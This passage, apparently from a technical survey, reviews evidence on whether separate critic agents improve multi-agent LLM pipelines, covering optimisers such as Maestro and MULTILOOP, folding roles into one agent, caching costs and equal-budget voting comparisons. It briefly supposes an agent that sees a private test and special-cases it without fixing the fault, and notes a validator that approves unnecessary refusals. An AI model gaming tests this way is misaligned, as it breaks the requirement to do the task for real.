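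Zhou and colleagues always include a critic in their basic execution block. They did not give the tests to a single agent and let it correct its own program in one conversation, so their results can't separate the value of running code from the value of having another agent read the output.

The order of the stages is also a problem. *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation* (2026) points out that MASS judges each structure with its current prompts, not with the prompts that further tuning would produce. MASS reduces the problem by tuning the blocks before it combines them, but only the winning structure gets the last round of tuning. Rankings can change during the search, as they did on MATH, where debate was the best single block but nine parallel answers overtook it once MASS started assembling pipelines. MASS could have dropped a critic too early if it needed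 more careful prompting than its rivals.

### Maestro adds a validator

*Maestro* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2025) is an optimiser that alternates between tuning prompts and changing structure. It tunes the prompts, along with settings such as the choice of model, while holding the structure fixed. It then keeps those settings and tries small changes to the structure, such as adding, removing or rewiring a call, or attaching a tool. Maestro starts each new structure with the existing prompts and tunes it briefly before scoring it. It accepts the change if the estimated score rises by a set margin. It also uses written feedback from the runs to decide what to try.

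Wang and colleagues tested Maestro with GPT-4.1 mini on IFBench, which measures how well a model follows rules about the form of its answer. They started from the same draft-and-correct pipeline that GEPA used. When Maestro could change only the prompts, it scored 56.12%, practically the same as GEPA's best result of 55.95%. When it was allowed to change the pipeline's structure, it added a validator, and the score rose to 59.18%.

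The validator is a separate critic in a fresh context. It receives the user's query and the corrected response, and its prompt ends with the instruction "Output only the violation bullets or OK, and nothing else." If the output is anything other than OK, ordinary code calls the corrector again with the list of violations. The program returns whatever the corrector produces, without another check.

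The change to the corrector's prompt is at least as interesting as the new call. When Maestro could change only prompts, it wrote one that, like GEPA's, describes the query as the sole input and never mentions the draft. The prompt tells the model to extract each requirement, plan an answer, mark every requirement PASS or FAIL, fix the failures and "Repeat until all PASS." This is effectively a single-agent routine preceded by a leftover drafting call. When Maestro could also change the structure, it wrote a prompt that tells the corrector to examine the draft and make minimal edits. Comparing 56.12% with 59.18% is therefore close to comparing an optimised self-audit with a separate critic.

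The gap of 3.06 points is too small to settle much. It amounts to nine of the 294 test answers, and each score has a standard error of up to about 2.9 points. Because both systems answered the same queries, the uncertainty in the difference may be smaller than for two independent samples, but Wang and colleagues do not report which answers changed. The validator also adds at least one call per query, and a rejection adds another. They did not try using those calls for a vote or for a second correction without a verdict. All the prompts changed along with the structure, so some of the gain may not come from the validator.

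RELAI.ai, which develops Maestro, wrote the report and withheld the technical details of the search. The scores for GEPA and MIPROv2 are those Agrawal and colleagues published, while Maestro's come from a reimplementation of the same pipeline. This weakens the claim that Maestro beats other optimisers, but it matters less for the validator, because Wang and colleagues ran both versions of their own system.

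Both the self-audit and the validator rely on the model's judgement. Their prompts call for pattern matching and exact counts, but the published program gives the validator no way to run code, so the model has to estimate a word count as it reads. A short script could count the words exactly. Under its prompt, the validator must also output OK for any standard refusal without checking the user's rules, so it approves even unnecessary refusals. Nobody outside the pipeline would notice the approval, because the program discards the verdict and returns only the text.

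Maestro made structural changes in three other applications, none of which added a critic. On HotpotQA, it added a call that extracts names to use in the next search, which raised the score from 70.3% to 72.3%. It gave an agent that answers questions about company finances a tool for calculating averages and growth rates. For an agent that interviews people about their finances, it added a record of the topics already covered, and the share of complete interviews rose from 66% with tuned prompts to 92%. Yue and colleagues would expect structure to matter more than prompts in all three cases, because the original pipeline lacked a step or lost information. They count missing verification as the same kind of fault, but warn that an expensive verifier after every small step can add delay without improving the result.

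Maestro can also remove a critic in principle. But if it accepts only changes that raise the score, it won't remove a useless call, because doing so leaves the score the same. The search in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* addresses unnecessary calls more directly, by having a second model look for them in each proposed pipeline.

### A bad rule from ten questions

*MULTILOOP* (Gottesman, Yona and colleagues, 2026) gave the optimiser even more freedom by having a coding agent improve a harness, meaning all the prompts, tools and program code around a model. In each of ten rounds, the coding agent read records of earlier runs, looked for recurring failures and edited the code. The tasks came from DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 difficult research questions. The agents in the harness used Gemini 3 Flash, and the coding agent used the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

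In the multi-agent version, an orchestrator divides the question among subagents, which each search in their own context and return an answer. The table shows the percentage of 890 test questions answered fully correctly, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±2 points.

| System | Before optimisation | Prompts only | Whole harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 68.7% | not tested | 65.5% |
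| Orchestrator with subagents | 67.3% | 64.6% | 71.9% |

Gottesman and colleagues traced the single agent's loss to one edit, so these figures alone are not good evidence that optimisation favours teams over single agents. The optimiser had added a rule that cut off the output of any tool after 30,000 characters. The rule worked on the training questions but not on the test questions, where the answer was presumably often further down the page. There were only ten training questions, because runs were expensive, and there was no separate validation set that might have exposed the problem. A person could restore the 68.7% agent by deleting the rule.

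The optimised team's subagents also took more steps per question, 250 compared with 152, and the average cost rose from $4.25 to $7.15. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the extra compute, and they did not give a single agent the same budget. They credit the jump that produced the best score to refinements of a new file-download tool and stricter instructions for formatting the final answer, both of which a single agent could use.

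Tuning only the team's prompts made things worse. The orchestrator called fewer subagents, each subagent worked longer, and 46% of subagents hit the 30-step limit, up from 19%.

MULTILOOP is thin evidence about critics, because its subagents are searchers. The coding agent was free to add a critic and didn't, but it avoided deep structural changes of every kind, so we can't conclude that it tried a critic and rejected it. Gottesman and colleagues examined 11 questions whose results changed completely. Nine improved, and two got worse because the orchestrator got stuck verifying. In one of those two, the task was to find which of the extinct species that had lived in Spain was seen most recently. The earlier system correctly chose a freshwater snail. The optimised orchestrator also found the snail, but then kept sending out subagents to make sure that no obscure insect had been seen later,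 which shows why a check that has to prove a negative needs a rule for when to stop.

### Tuning gets harder as teams grow

A critic adds at least one more prompt to tune, and the optimiser usually gets a score only for the final answer. If the answer is wrong, the generator may have made the mistake, the critic may have missed it, or the critic may have caused it.

In *MAS-PromptBench*, Bai and Shi (2026) measured how much prompt tuning helps different teams. They extended GEPA to tune each agent's prompt in turn while keeping the structure fixed. Across nine benchmarks, tuning raised a single agent's average score by 4.2 points. The average change for four kinds of team ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

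They varied the team size on two of the benchmarks, HotpotQA and a set of programming problems. Tuning raised the average score by 2.4 points with two agents and 0.6 with four, but lowered it by 0.9 with eight and 2.1 with ten. In the worst case, the HotpotQA score of ten agents working under a coordinator fell from 17% to 5%. Many of the scores move in steps of 1 or 2 points, which suggests test sets of 100 tasks or fewer, so the individual results are noisy. But the average gain falls with each increase in team size.

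The single agent gained more from tuning but still averaged only 54.1% afterwards, while the four kinds of team averaged between 56.2% and 59.0% before any tuning, using more model calls per task. The tuned single agent beat all the teams on only two of the nine benchmarks. It scored 39% on HotpotQA, where no team exceeded 32% before or after tuning, and 79% on API-Bank, a test of tool use, where no team exceeded 77%.

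None of these teams includes a dedicated critic, but one kind has a step with a similar function. On programming tasks, its agents exchange messages once, and the system then picks the program that does best on tests. On APPS, a set of programming problems, this team scored 86% with or without tuning, compared with 66% for the tuned single agent. Two teams without the selection step still reached 84% after tuning, so that step explains little of the lead over the single agent.

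Bai and Shi also found that tuning helped more when agents sent each other messages with fixed fields, such as status, confidence and evidence. The average gain was 4.3 points, compared with 1.6 for free text. A critic's verdict with a list of faults is that sort of message, so critics may be easier to tune than other agents, but this is an untested guess.

### Tuning a pipeline that has to keep its critic

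Some optimisers for teams of agents are not allowed to remove a critic. *MASPO* (2026) tunes the prompts of several agents together, and its standing instructions require that each agent's "core role and responsibilities MUST be preserved". *CEPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds on MASPO and other optimisers. It gives every agent the same coordinator prompt, with rules for working together, followed by the agent's own executor prompt, with directions for its job. The optimiser tunes the coordinator prompt first, then the executor prompts.

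One of their test systems, DocAgent, answers questions about long documents. An actor drafts an answer, a reviewer criticises it and a reflector revises it. CEPO raised DocAgent's average score on five benchmarks from 70.0% to 72.7%. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 59.5% to 67.4%. For maths and programming tasks, Kim and colleagues paired a predictor, which answers, with a reflector. The average score was 68.8% with the original prompts, 72.9% with MASPO and 73.9% with CEPO added.

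Prompt tuning can improve a pipeline with a critic, just as it can improve a single agent. But Kim and colleagues never tuned the actor or the predictor alone, so their results don't show whether the critic is still worth having after tuning.

They ran another of their systems, MDocAgent, with and without an agent called CRITIC. Despite its name, CRITIC identifies important clues in the document for the agents that read its text and images. The agent that writes the final answer doesn't see CRITIC's output. The table shows the accuracy of three teams on 847 questions, without and with CRITIC. PE2 is an ordinary prompt optimiser.

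| Rest of the team | Original prompts | Tuned with PE2 | Tuned with PE2 and CEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, text, summary | 52.2 → 52.1 | 47.5 → 56.1 | 55.5 → 57.0 |
| General, image, summary | 55.0 → 55.1 | 58.8 → 58.7 | 59.9 → 59.6 |
| General, text, image, summary | 55.4 → 54.1 | 57.7 → 57.9 | 59.6 → 61.0 |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Only the 8.6-point change in the top row is clearly larger than chance, and in that row PE2 had made the smaller team worse than it was with its original prompts. Before tuning, the general agent alone scored 54.3%, and all five agents together scored 54.1%. Kim and colleagues did not tune the general agent on its own, though that would have been the most useful comparison.

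They tested which agent's directions were worth tuning. With only the shared rules tuned, the full team scored 58.6%. Also tuning the general agent's directions raised the score to 61.0%, while tuning CRITIC's instead lowered it to 58.0% and tuning every agent's lowered it to 56.9%. The general agent writes the first answer, so the best result here came from improving the generator and leaving the other agents' directions unchanged.

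### Critics as distinct from extra agents

Most of the extra agents that these searches kept or added were additional answerers, debaters and searchers, or a call that picks out names, rather than critics. A multi-agent pipeline's win over a single agent is poor evidence for critics in particular, because the same calls might do more good producing independent answers. On MATH, MASS could use critics or additional independent answers, and it chose nine answers and no critic.

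The searches kept critics mainly where they had something definite to check against, which was test results on the Python exercises and a list of explicit rules on IFBench. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an automatically evolved harness for hardware design tasks passed 35.6% more functional tests than a reference system that already had a verification loop. The evolved harness included diagnostics during generation and an auxiliary review. But these were introduced together, as they were in MASS, so the review may have added little. Again, there was no comparison with a single agent that had the same diagnostics.

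As with GEPA, the scores that guided these searches covered only the final output, so a search could drop a critic even if its verdicts were useful. For example, the useful critic from the earlier arithmetic rejects 60% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones. If it could only approve or reject drafts, with no revision afterwards, it would change no answers, so a search that rewards accurate answers and penalises calls would always remove it.

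A different metric could keep it. Suppose an approved right answer earns 1 point, an approved wrong answer costs c points, and a rejected answer counts for nothing. In the earlier notation, approving everything earns p − c(1 − p) per task on average. With the critic, the average is p(1 − f) − c(1 − p)(1 − d). The critic is worth having, before the cost of its calls, if

c > pf / [(1 − p)d].

If the generator is right 70% of the time, the threshold is 0.07/0.18, or about 0.4, so the critic is worth keeping even if a wrong approval does only half as much harm as a right one does good. The threshold rises to 0.095/0.03, or about 3.2, for a generator that is right 95% of the time, so the same critic is worth keeping only if a wrong approval does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. The developer has to include this ratio of harm to good in the metric before the search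 begins.

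## Folding generator and critic into one agent

A developer can give the critic's job to the agent that does the rest of the work, instead of dropping the critic altogether. Two papers from January 2026 do this with existing pipelines. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* runs each role as a turn in one long conversation, while *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) puts all the roles into a single model call. Both papers set out conditions under which the change is supposed not to affect the output, and accuracy mostly holds up in both papers' experiments. But many of the critics described so far don't meet those conditions.

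### One conversation with several roles

The first paper calls a pipeline homogeneous if all its agents share one base model and differ only in their prompts, tools and positions, and heterogeneous if they use two or more base models. Its proof, outlined in the first section, covers only homogeneous pipelines.

In the proof, the base model b samples each message from the distribution b(· | p_i, h), where p_i is the prompt for the current role and h is the history so far. The single agent samples from the same distribution at every step.

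The condition that the model uses no randomness, or that both systems use the same random numbers, is stricter than necessary. Two systems that sample independently from the same distributions still have the same distribution over transcripts. They need shared random numbers only if each individual transcript has to match. The assumption that matters most for critics is that every role reads the whole history h, which appears only in the notation and not among the stated conditions.

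The program in the experiments also switches roles differently from the one in the proof. In the proof, the single agent replaces its system message (the block of instructions at the top of the context) whenever the role changes. In the experiments, the program adds each new role prompt to the end of the conversation as a user message and leaves the earlier role prompts in place. The agent therefore still has the generator's instructions in its context when it acts as the critic. If the generator was told to keep the code short and skip input validation, the critic might accept a missing check that the original critic would have flagged.

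The researchers suggest replacing old turns with a summary in long conversations, and say their proposition still holds if the choice of roles stays the same. That seems wrong unless the original pipeline used the same summaries. Even if the same role comes next, the model would be reading different text, so it could write something different.

### What the cache saves

Role prompts go at the end to save computation. Before a model can write anything, it has to process every token in its context and compute intermediate values called keys and values. A KV cache stores these so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. The stored values for each token depend on everything before it, so exact reuse works only if a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. Changing the system message at the top makes the stored values for everything after it unusable.

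Suppose a task is 1,000 tokens, the draft is 500 and the critique is 200, not counting role prompts. With three separate calls and no cache, the model processes 1,000 input tokens for the generator, 1,500 for the critic and 1,700 for the reviser, for a total of 4,200. In one conversation with a cache, it processes only the new tokens at each step, which are 1,000, then 500, then 200, for a total of 1,700.

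The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, through OpenAI's paid service. They estimated the savings from caching by charging for each message in the final conversation once, as if cached tokens were free, rather than measuring the savings directly. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024), cached input for that model cost half the normal price, and only prompts longer than 1,024 tokens qualified. In the example above, the first call is too short to leave anything in the cache, so only the reviser's call gets a discount, on 1,408 tokens, and the bill falls by about 17% instead of 60%. Some pipelines in the experiments would have got no discount. For example, the one that the paper's own search designed for HumanEval used 488 input tokens per problem across all its calls.

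The cost estimates have other problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the estimated cost of one pipeline fell from $1.13 to $0.70, but nearly two fifths of the drop came from shorter outputs, which caching doesn't explain. On HotpotQA, the reported cost fell from $1.44 to $0.53. The published token counts and prices reproduce the $1.44, but give about $0.98 instead of $0.53.

The researchers measured speed on HumanEval with Qwen-3 8B, which they could run themselves. One pipeline took 55.0 seconds per problem with separate calls and 53.5 in one conversation. In a more compact pipeline, moving from separate calls to one conversation raised the time from 4.3 seconds to 4.8 and cut throughput from 2.47 problems per second to 1.70. The single conversation saved little or no time in these tests, partly because the model wrote slightly longer responses in the compact pipeline.

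Caching has become much cheaper since then. According to OpenAI's current guide, cached input for recent models costs 5% or 10% of the normal price, with a 25% surcharge for storing it. At the 10% rate, ten requests that share the same long beginning cost 2.15 times as much as one uncached request, instead of 10 times. For long conversations, the idealised estimate is now much closer to the real bill. From GPT-6.2 onwards, the service can place a request's instructions after the conversation and leave them out of later turns, so a developer can swap role prompts as the proof requires and still keep the cache.

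None of this requires the critic to share the generator's conversation. *Efficient Serving for Dynamic Agent Workflows with Prediction-based KV-Cache Management* (2026) describes a serving system in which separate agents reuse stored values when their prompts begin with the same text, such as tool descriptions and documents. If the pipeline puts a long specification first and the role prompt after it, a critic in a fresh context can reuse the specification's stored values without receiving the generator's reasoning.

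Approximate methods also reuse stored values when the beginnings differ. With four agents on GSM8K, *KVCOMM* (2025) reused 95% of the stored values and lost less than 2.5% in accuracy. Reuse may affect critics more than the loss in accuracy shows. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems*, had a small Llama model judge four candidate answers and pick the best. In one test with general-knowledge questions, KVCOMM lowered accuracy only from 49.0% to 47.1%, but the judge picked the same candidate as it did without reuse only 58% of the time.

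Reuse seems to work worst when agents have conflicting aims. *LatentRemedy* (2026) gave two agents the same text with opposing instructions. For example, one evaluated a job offer as the employer and the other as the employee. Without a reasoning step, existing repair methods recovered at most 13.5% of the performance lost through reuse. In *RebaseKV* (2026), the next agent starts writing with approximate values while the system computes the exact ones, which then replace them.

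### What happened to the scores

The paper tested pipelines from two automatic designers. AFlow is an earlier program that searches for good pipelines. OneFlow, the paper's own, adds cost to the search's objective and uses two models. A designer proposes a change, then a reviewer looks for mistakes and unnecessary calls. (So a project about doing without separate agents relied on a separate critic of its own. The reviewer also received the costs and scores of earlier candidates, which the designer did not.)

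The table shows average scores over three runs with GPT-4o mini. HotpotQA and DROP use F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 131 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP | 341 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,055 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
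| MATH | 486 | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA | 800 | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 800 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

The paper concludes that one agent matches or slightly exceeds the separate agents. The results support this for OneFlow's pipelines. AFlow's pipelines scored lower with a single agent on four of the six benchmarks, and on HotpotQA the single conversation scored below one plain answer from the same model, which got 71.1. The three runs there varied by only a few tenths of a point, so run-to-run noise doesn't explain the drop. It may occur because some AFlow pipelines generate several answers and combine them. In a shared conversation, the model writes each answer after the first with the earlier ones in view, so the answers are no longer independent. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

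OneFlow's perfect match on HotpotQA is less impressive than it looks because the pipeline was presumably a single call already, with nothing to fold. Both versions used 1,559 input tokens and 190 output tokens, at the same cost.

With Qwen-3 8B, the AFlow pipeline scored 86.8% on HumanEval with separate agents and 90.5% when run as one conversation, a difference of about five problems. The researchers also report that the two setups performed equally well on 180 travel-planning tasks. All these scores are for whole pipelines, which may include reviewers, formatters and agents that pick among answers. They are evidence that sharing a conversation often does little harm, but they don't isolate the effect on a critic or show whether its verdicts stayed the same.

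### A pilot with two base models

The researchers also ran AFlow's search with two models available, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The search instructions required meaningful roles for both, and one suggestion was to draft with GPT-4o mini and verify with Haiku. The table compares the mixed pipelines with OneFlow's single conversation and with the best score from any pipeline that used only one of the two models.

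| Benchmark | Mixed pipeline | OneFlow, one conversation (GPT-4o mini) | Best with one base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| MBPP | 80.0 | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| MATH | 55.7 | 54.1 | 55.6 |
| HotpotQA | 75.1 | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| DROP | 85.5 | 81.7 | 87.5 |

The mixed pipelines beat OneFlow's conversation on four benchmarks by 0.3 to 3.8 points, but cost 2 to 14 times as much. They never did noticeably better than the best pipeline with one base model. This is limited evidence against using a second model as a critic, because the search could use the second model for anything. An experiment on critics would need to hold the generator fixed and change only the model that checks its work. The researchers call this a pilot and say that a well-designed mixture could be very beneficial.

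### Turning roles into skills

Li goes further and removes the separate calls. A skill, in this sense, has a short description that the model uses to choose it, instructions for carrying it out, and sometimes an external tool. Li calls the conversion of agents into skills compilation, and it has three phases:

1. A model breaks each agent's role prompt down into capabilities. A critic's prompt might yield "review the code for bugs" and "compare the code with the specification".
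2. Each capability becomes a skill. If it needs something outside the model, such as a code interpreter, the skill gets that tool. Otherwise, the model carries out the skill just by writing.
3. The links between agents become instructions about output. If the critic used to pass its findings to a refiner, the critique skill gets a line requiring output that the refine skill can use.

Li's experiments used only skills without tools. For programming tasks, a coder, a critic and a refiner became three parts of one response. For GSM8K, the parts had labels such as [DECOMPOSE], [SOLVE] and [VERIFY].

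Li's version is much closer to the single routine of the first section than OneFlow's conversation is. OneFlow still makes several calls, and ordinary code determines which role comes next, so the critic gets a turn whenever the pipeline requires one. In Li's version, the model controls the whole sequence while writing one response, so it could write "[VERIFY] The solution is correct" and stop there.

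### When compilation is supposed to work

Li calls a pipeline compilable if some single agent with skills gives every possible output with the same probability, for every input. The paper states that this holds if and only if a pipeline meets three conditions:

- Serial communication: the agents' messages can go in a sequence without losing information.
- Shared history: each agent's output depends only on the history that all of them share, with no private state.
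- One base model: all the agents use the same one.

Li then sorts common structures by whether they are compilable.

| Structure | Compilable, according to Li |
|---|---|
| Pipeline, with each agent passing work to the next | Yes |
| Router that assigns work to several agents, then an aggregator | Yes |
| Writer and critic in a loop | Yes |
| Debate between opponents | No |
| Independent samples, with the best one chosen | No |
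| Agents with private information | No |

Li gives no proof, and the argument has gaps. The formal version of the first condition requires a topological ordering of the agents, a sequence in which every link points forwards. A loop between a writer and a critic has no such ordering, because each comes after the other. The table's "yes" for loops makes sense only if every new draft and critique counts as a separate step.

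It is also hard to see why debate fails if the writer-critic loop passes. Two debaters that share a base model and a full transcript meet all three conditions once their rounds are put in order. Their opposing aims come from their prompts, and the proof in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* holds for any prompts. A critic told to find every fault also has an aim opposed to the writer's.

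Li's single call doesn't strictly satisfy the definition even for compilable structures, because it includes the instructions for every role from the start. The coder's prompt in the original pipeline doesn't mention what the critic will look for, but the compiled version has the critique instructions in context while the model writes the first draft. This changes the distribution of outputs, whether it leads to better drafts or to careless ones that rely on the later steps.

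The "only if" half depends on what counts as one agent. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) points out that a single program can simulate any multi-agent system, including its private messages, with modest overhead. But that program could still call the model with a separate context for the critic. A developer who puts everything inside one program, or calls it one agent, therefore still has to decide what each call receives as input.

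### What Li measured

Li compared the two versions on three benchmarks, using GPT-4o mini throughout.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, separate agents | Accuracy, one call | Tokens | Seconds | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94% | 92% | 1,407 → 616 | 10.6 → 7.5 | 3 → 1 |
| HumanEval | 100% | 100% | 1,400 → 749 | 7.2 → 3.0 | 3 → 1 |
| HotpotQA | 84% | 88% | 4,359 → 1,816 | 11.7 → 4.6 | 4 → 1 |

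On average, tokens fell by 54% and time by 50%. Most of this reduction must come from not resending the task and intermediate results with each call, and it doesn't depend on a cache. These figures are measurements, unlike OneFlow's estimated savings.

The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence. Li does not report the number of problems in each test, but every score is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 problems per benchmark. If there were 50, the loss on GSM8K is one problem and the gain on HotpotQA is two. Each of those scores would have a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so the data would be compatible with a moderate loss or a moderate gain.

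The HumanEval result doesn't show how well the critic did its job of finding bugs, because Li scored the programs only for valid syntax, meaning that Python could parse them. A function that returns the largest number when the task asks for the smallest would pass. Both versions would score 100% even if the critic missed every bug. There were probably bugs to find, since a plain answer from the same base model scored 89.1% in the OneFlow experiments, which ran the programs against tests.

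GSM8K is therefore the only one of the three tests where a dedicated checker could have affected the score, since the HotpotQA roles were planning, retrieval, reasoning and summarising. Li does not report how often the verify step rejected a solution in either version, so readers cannot tell whether the step had any effect. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) cites the work as showing "competitive reasoning accuracy on standard benchmarks", which is a reasonable summary of the table but does not mention these limitations.

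Most of Li's paper is about a different limit, which is how many skills one agent can choose from reliably. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o chose the right skill more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Similar skill descriptions caused many of the errors, and choosing a category first helped. A generator, a critic and a reviser need only a handful of skills, so this limit matters only when folding a much larger team into one agent.

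### Folding the tools without the procedure

A single agent doesn't have to inherit everything from the old pipeline. In *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) separate a pipeline's tools and knowledge, which expand what an agent can do, from its guidance, such as the order of stages and the conditions for moving on. They tested the guidance on problems that require estimating causal effects from data, using agents that already had the same tools and knowledge. Adding the original pipeline's guidance raised the normalised score by 19.6 points when the metric was whether the agent chose the right statistical method, but lowered it by 10.3 points on the same problems when the metric was how close the final estimate was to the true value.

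They explain this with a quantity F = 1 − ρ. They run an agent several times on the same problem and compare the runs in pairs. ρ is the rank correlation between the difference in two runs' behaviour and the difference in their scores. If F is near 0, the more two runs differ in approach, the more their scores differ, so steering the agent towards an approach that works should help. If F is near 1, differences in approach have little relation to differences in score, and strict guidance may only rule out other good approaches. In one set of estimates, F was about 0.55 for choosing the method and 0.85 for the numerical error. Across 16 comparisons, the benefit of guidance fell as F rose, with a correlation of −0.80.

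A critic's checklist written into a single routine is partly guidance of this kind. An instruction such as "Confirm that you used the approved method" may help if the method determines the result and hinder the agent if it doesn't. The 19.6 and 10.3 points measure the effect of the guidance as a whole, not the contribution of any checks within it.

### Critics that don't fit the conditions

Li's conditions and the OneFlow proposition apply to writer-critic loops only if the critic already had the whole history. The critics in Anthropic's stack example, Self-Refine and Maestro's IFBench pipeline did not have it.

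Suppose the task is to return the median of a list. The generator assumes in its reasoning that the list will be sorted, and its code returns the middle item. For the list 3, 1, 2 the code returns 1, but the median is 2. A fresh-context critic gets the task x and the code y, and draws its verdict from b(· | p, x, y). After folding, the critic also gets the reasoning z and draws from b(· | p, x, z, y). The proof does not rule out that the critic rejects the code 80% of the time without the reasoning and 40% with it, in which case the two systems differ from that step on. The reasoning could also help the critic. If z mentions a file that guarantees sorted input, the fresh-context critic might wrongly reject code that the folded one would accept. Experiments, discussed later, are needed to determine whether the reasoning helps or hurts. The difference should be smallest in the first round if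 the generator writes no reasoning before its draft, because the history then contains little except the task and the draft.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) compares reviewers that get the full history, the full history plus an earlier review, the original prompt and the finished work, or only the finished work. The equivalence applies only to the first two kinds, but practical advice often recommends the others. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests asking for a subagent that hasn't seen the discussion when unbiased analysis matters. Teaching slides from UT Austin show how to do this for code by saving the changes to a file and starting a new session that reads only that file and a review prompt.

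A critic with different weights from the generator doesn't meet the condition that both use a single base model. Suppose model A has learned the wrong date for the death of Ali Qushji, the astronomer from the earlier HoVer example, and writes it in a draft. As a critic, A accepts the date 90% of the time, while model B, which has learned the right one, accepts it 20% of the time. If A plays both roles in one conversation, it still accepts the date 90% of the time, and a prompt to act as an independent historian doesn't add the missing fact. A and B would give different verdicts even with unlimited computation. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* says that one model can't simulate a mixed pipeline because different models can't share a cache, but a cache only saves computation.

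Private tests break the condition of shared history. Suppose the critic secretly tests the stack by pushing 2, 1 and 1, popping once and asking for the minimum. If one agent does both jobs in one conversation, it can only use this test if the test appears in the history. The agent would then see the test when writing the next draft, and could add a special case for that sequence without fixing the fault.

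If the tests already exist, a developer can get around this by putting them behind a tool that runs the program and returns only "pass" or "fail". The tool is deterministic and all the roles get the same result, so the pipeline meets the conditions of the proposition, and one agent can do all the remaining work while the tests stay secret. This doesn't work for Sion and April's verifier, which wrote its own tests from the specification. Some model call has to write those tests in a context that the builder never receives, and that call is a separate critic.

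## Single and multi-agent systems given equal thinking tokens

A pipeline with a critic usually uses more computation than a single agent that answers once. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven model calls, one for the first draft and two for each round. A developer could instead use seven calls for a majority vote, which usually beats a single answer without any criticism. So if a pipeline with a critic beats a single answer, either the criticism or the extra computation could be responsible.

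*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared Self-Refine and other methods with voting on small Qwen models. On grade-school maths problems, the largest model (7 billion parameters) scored 88.7% with a single answer of about 291 tokens. Self-Refine got the same score using 1,374 tokens, while voting with that many tokens scored 92.3%. Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single answer in five of the six settings. Across 36 comparisons of seven methods against voting with equal tokens, voting reliably won ten and reliably lost none.

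Part of the loss came from models choosing poorly among candidate answers. Mirzaei had each model pick the best of eight answers, then compared its pick with the result of a vote among the same eight. On competition maths, the 3-billion-parameter model's picks were right 52.0% of the time, while voting was right 69.3% of the time. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 1.3 points, well within chance, so larger models may not have this weakness.

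### Debate against majority voting

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. After two rounds, the debate had produced nine responses and scored 83.0%, while a vote among nine responses scored 88.2%. The debate did slightly better than a vote among three answers (82.5%), which matches it on the number of agents but not the number of responses.

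Debate can recover right answers that a vote would rarely pick, though. On problems where exactly one of four agents was right at first, Yang and colleagues found that debate had reached the right answer 64% of the time after four rounds. On very hard competition problems, where right answers are rare, debate sometimes came out slightly ahead of voting with their smaller models, but only by a problem or two out of 60.

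Matching the number of responses doesn't account for all the tokens debate uses. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debates among small models generated about as many tokens as nine independent answers, but processed 3.4 times as many in total because the agents kept rereading the transcript. Despite the extra processing, debate outperformed a single answer but not a vote among nine.

The systems being compared can also differ in their prompts. Huang and colleagues found that Self-Refine's feedback prompt for one writing task contained requirements that the generator's prompt left out. With the original prompts, one call scored 53.0% and the seven-call loop scored 61.1%. When they put the full requirements in the first prompt, one call scored 81.8% and adding the loop lowered the score to 75.1%, which suggests that the critic had mostly been making up for the incomplete first prompt.

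*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gave a single agent a longer instruction to work carefully, try several approaches and verify. On hard general-knowledge questions, this raised a Ministral model's score from 53.7% to 70.0% using about 1,500 tokens, while a debate scored 62.0% using about 28,600. But on hard arithmetic, the same instruction lowered the model's score from 24.7% to 18.7%, so the instruction is not a safe substitute for a checking step.

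### Five teams and one agent on the same budget

Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (April 2026) reports a larger comparison, using models that reason at length before they answer. Thinking tokens are the tokens in that intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. The models were Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

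The questions came from FRAMES and from the four-step part of MuSiQue. A multi-hop question requires a chain of facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director and then the river that runs through it. The published prompts include no documents or search tool, so the models had to answer from memory. Tran and Kiela tested five teams:

- Sequential: a planner breaks the question into steps, workers take them in turn, and an aggregator writes the answer.
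- Subtask-parallel: workers solve separate parts at the same time.
- Parallel roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the question, and an aggregator combines their outputs.
- Debate: two agents answer, each criticises and improves the other's answer, and a judge picks one.
- Ensemble: several agents answer independently and a judge picks one.

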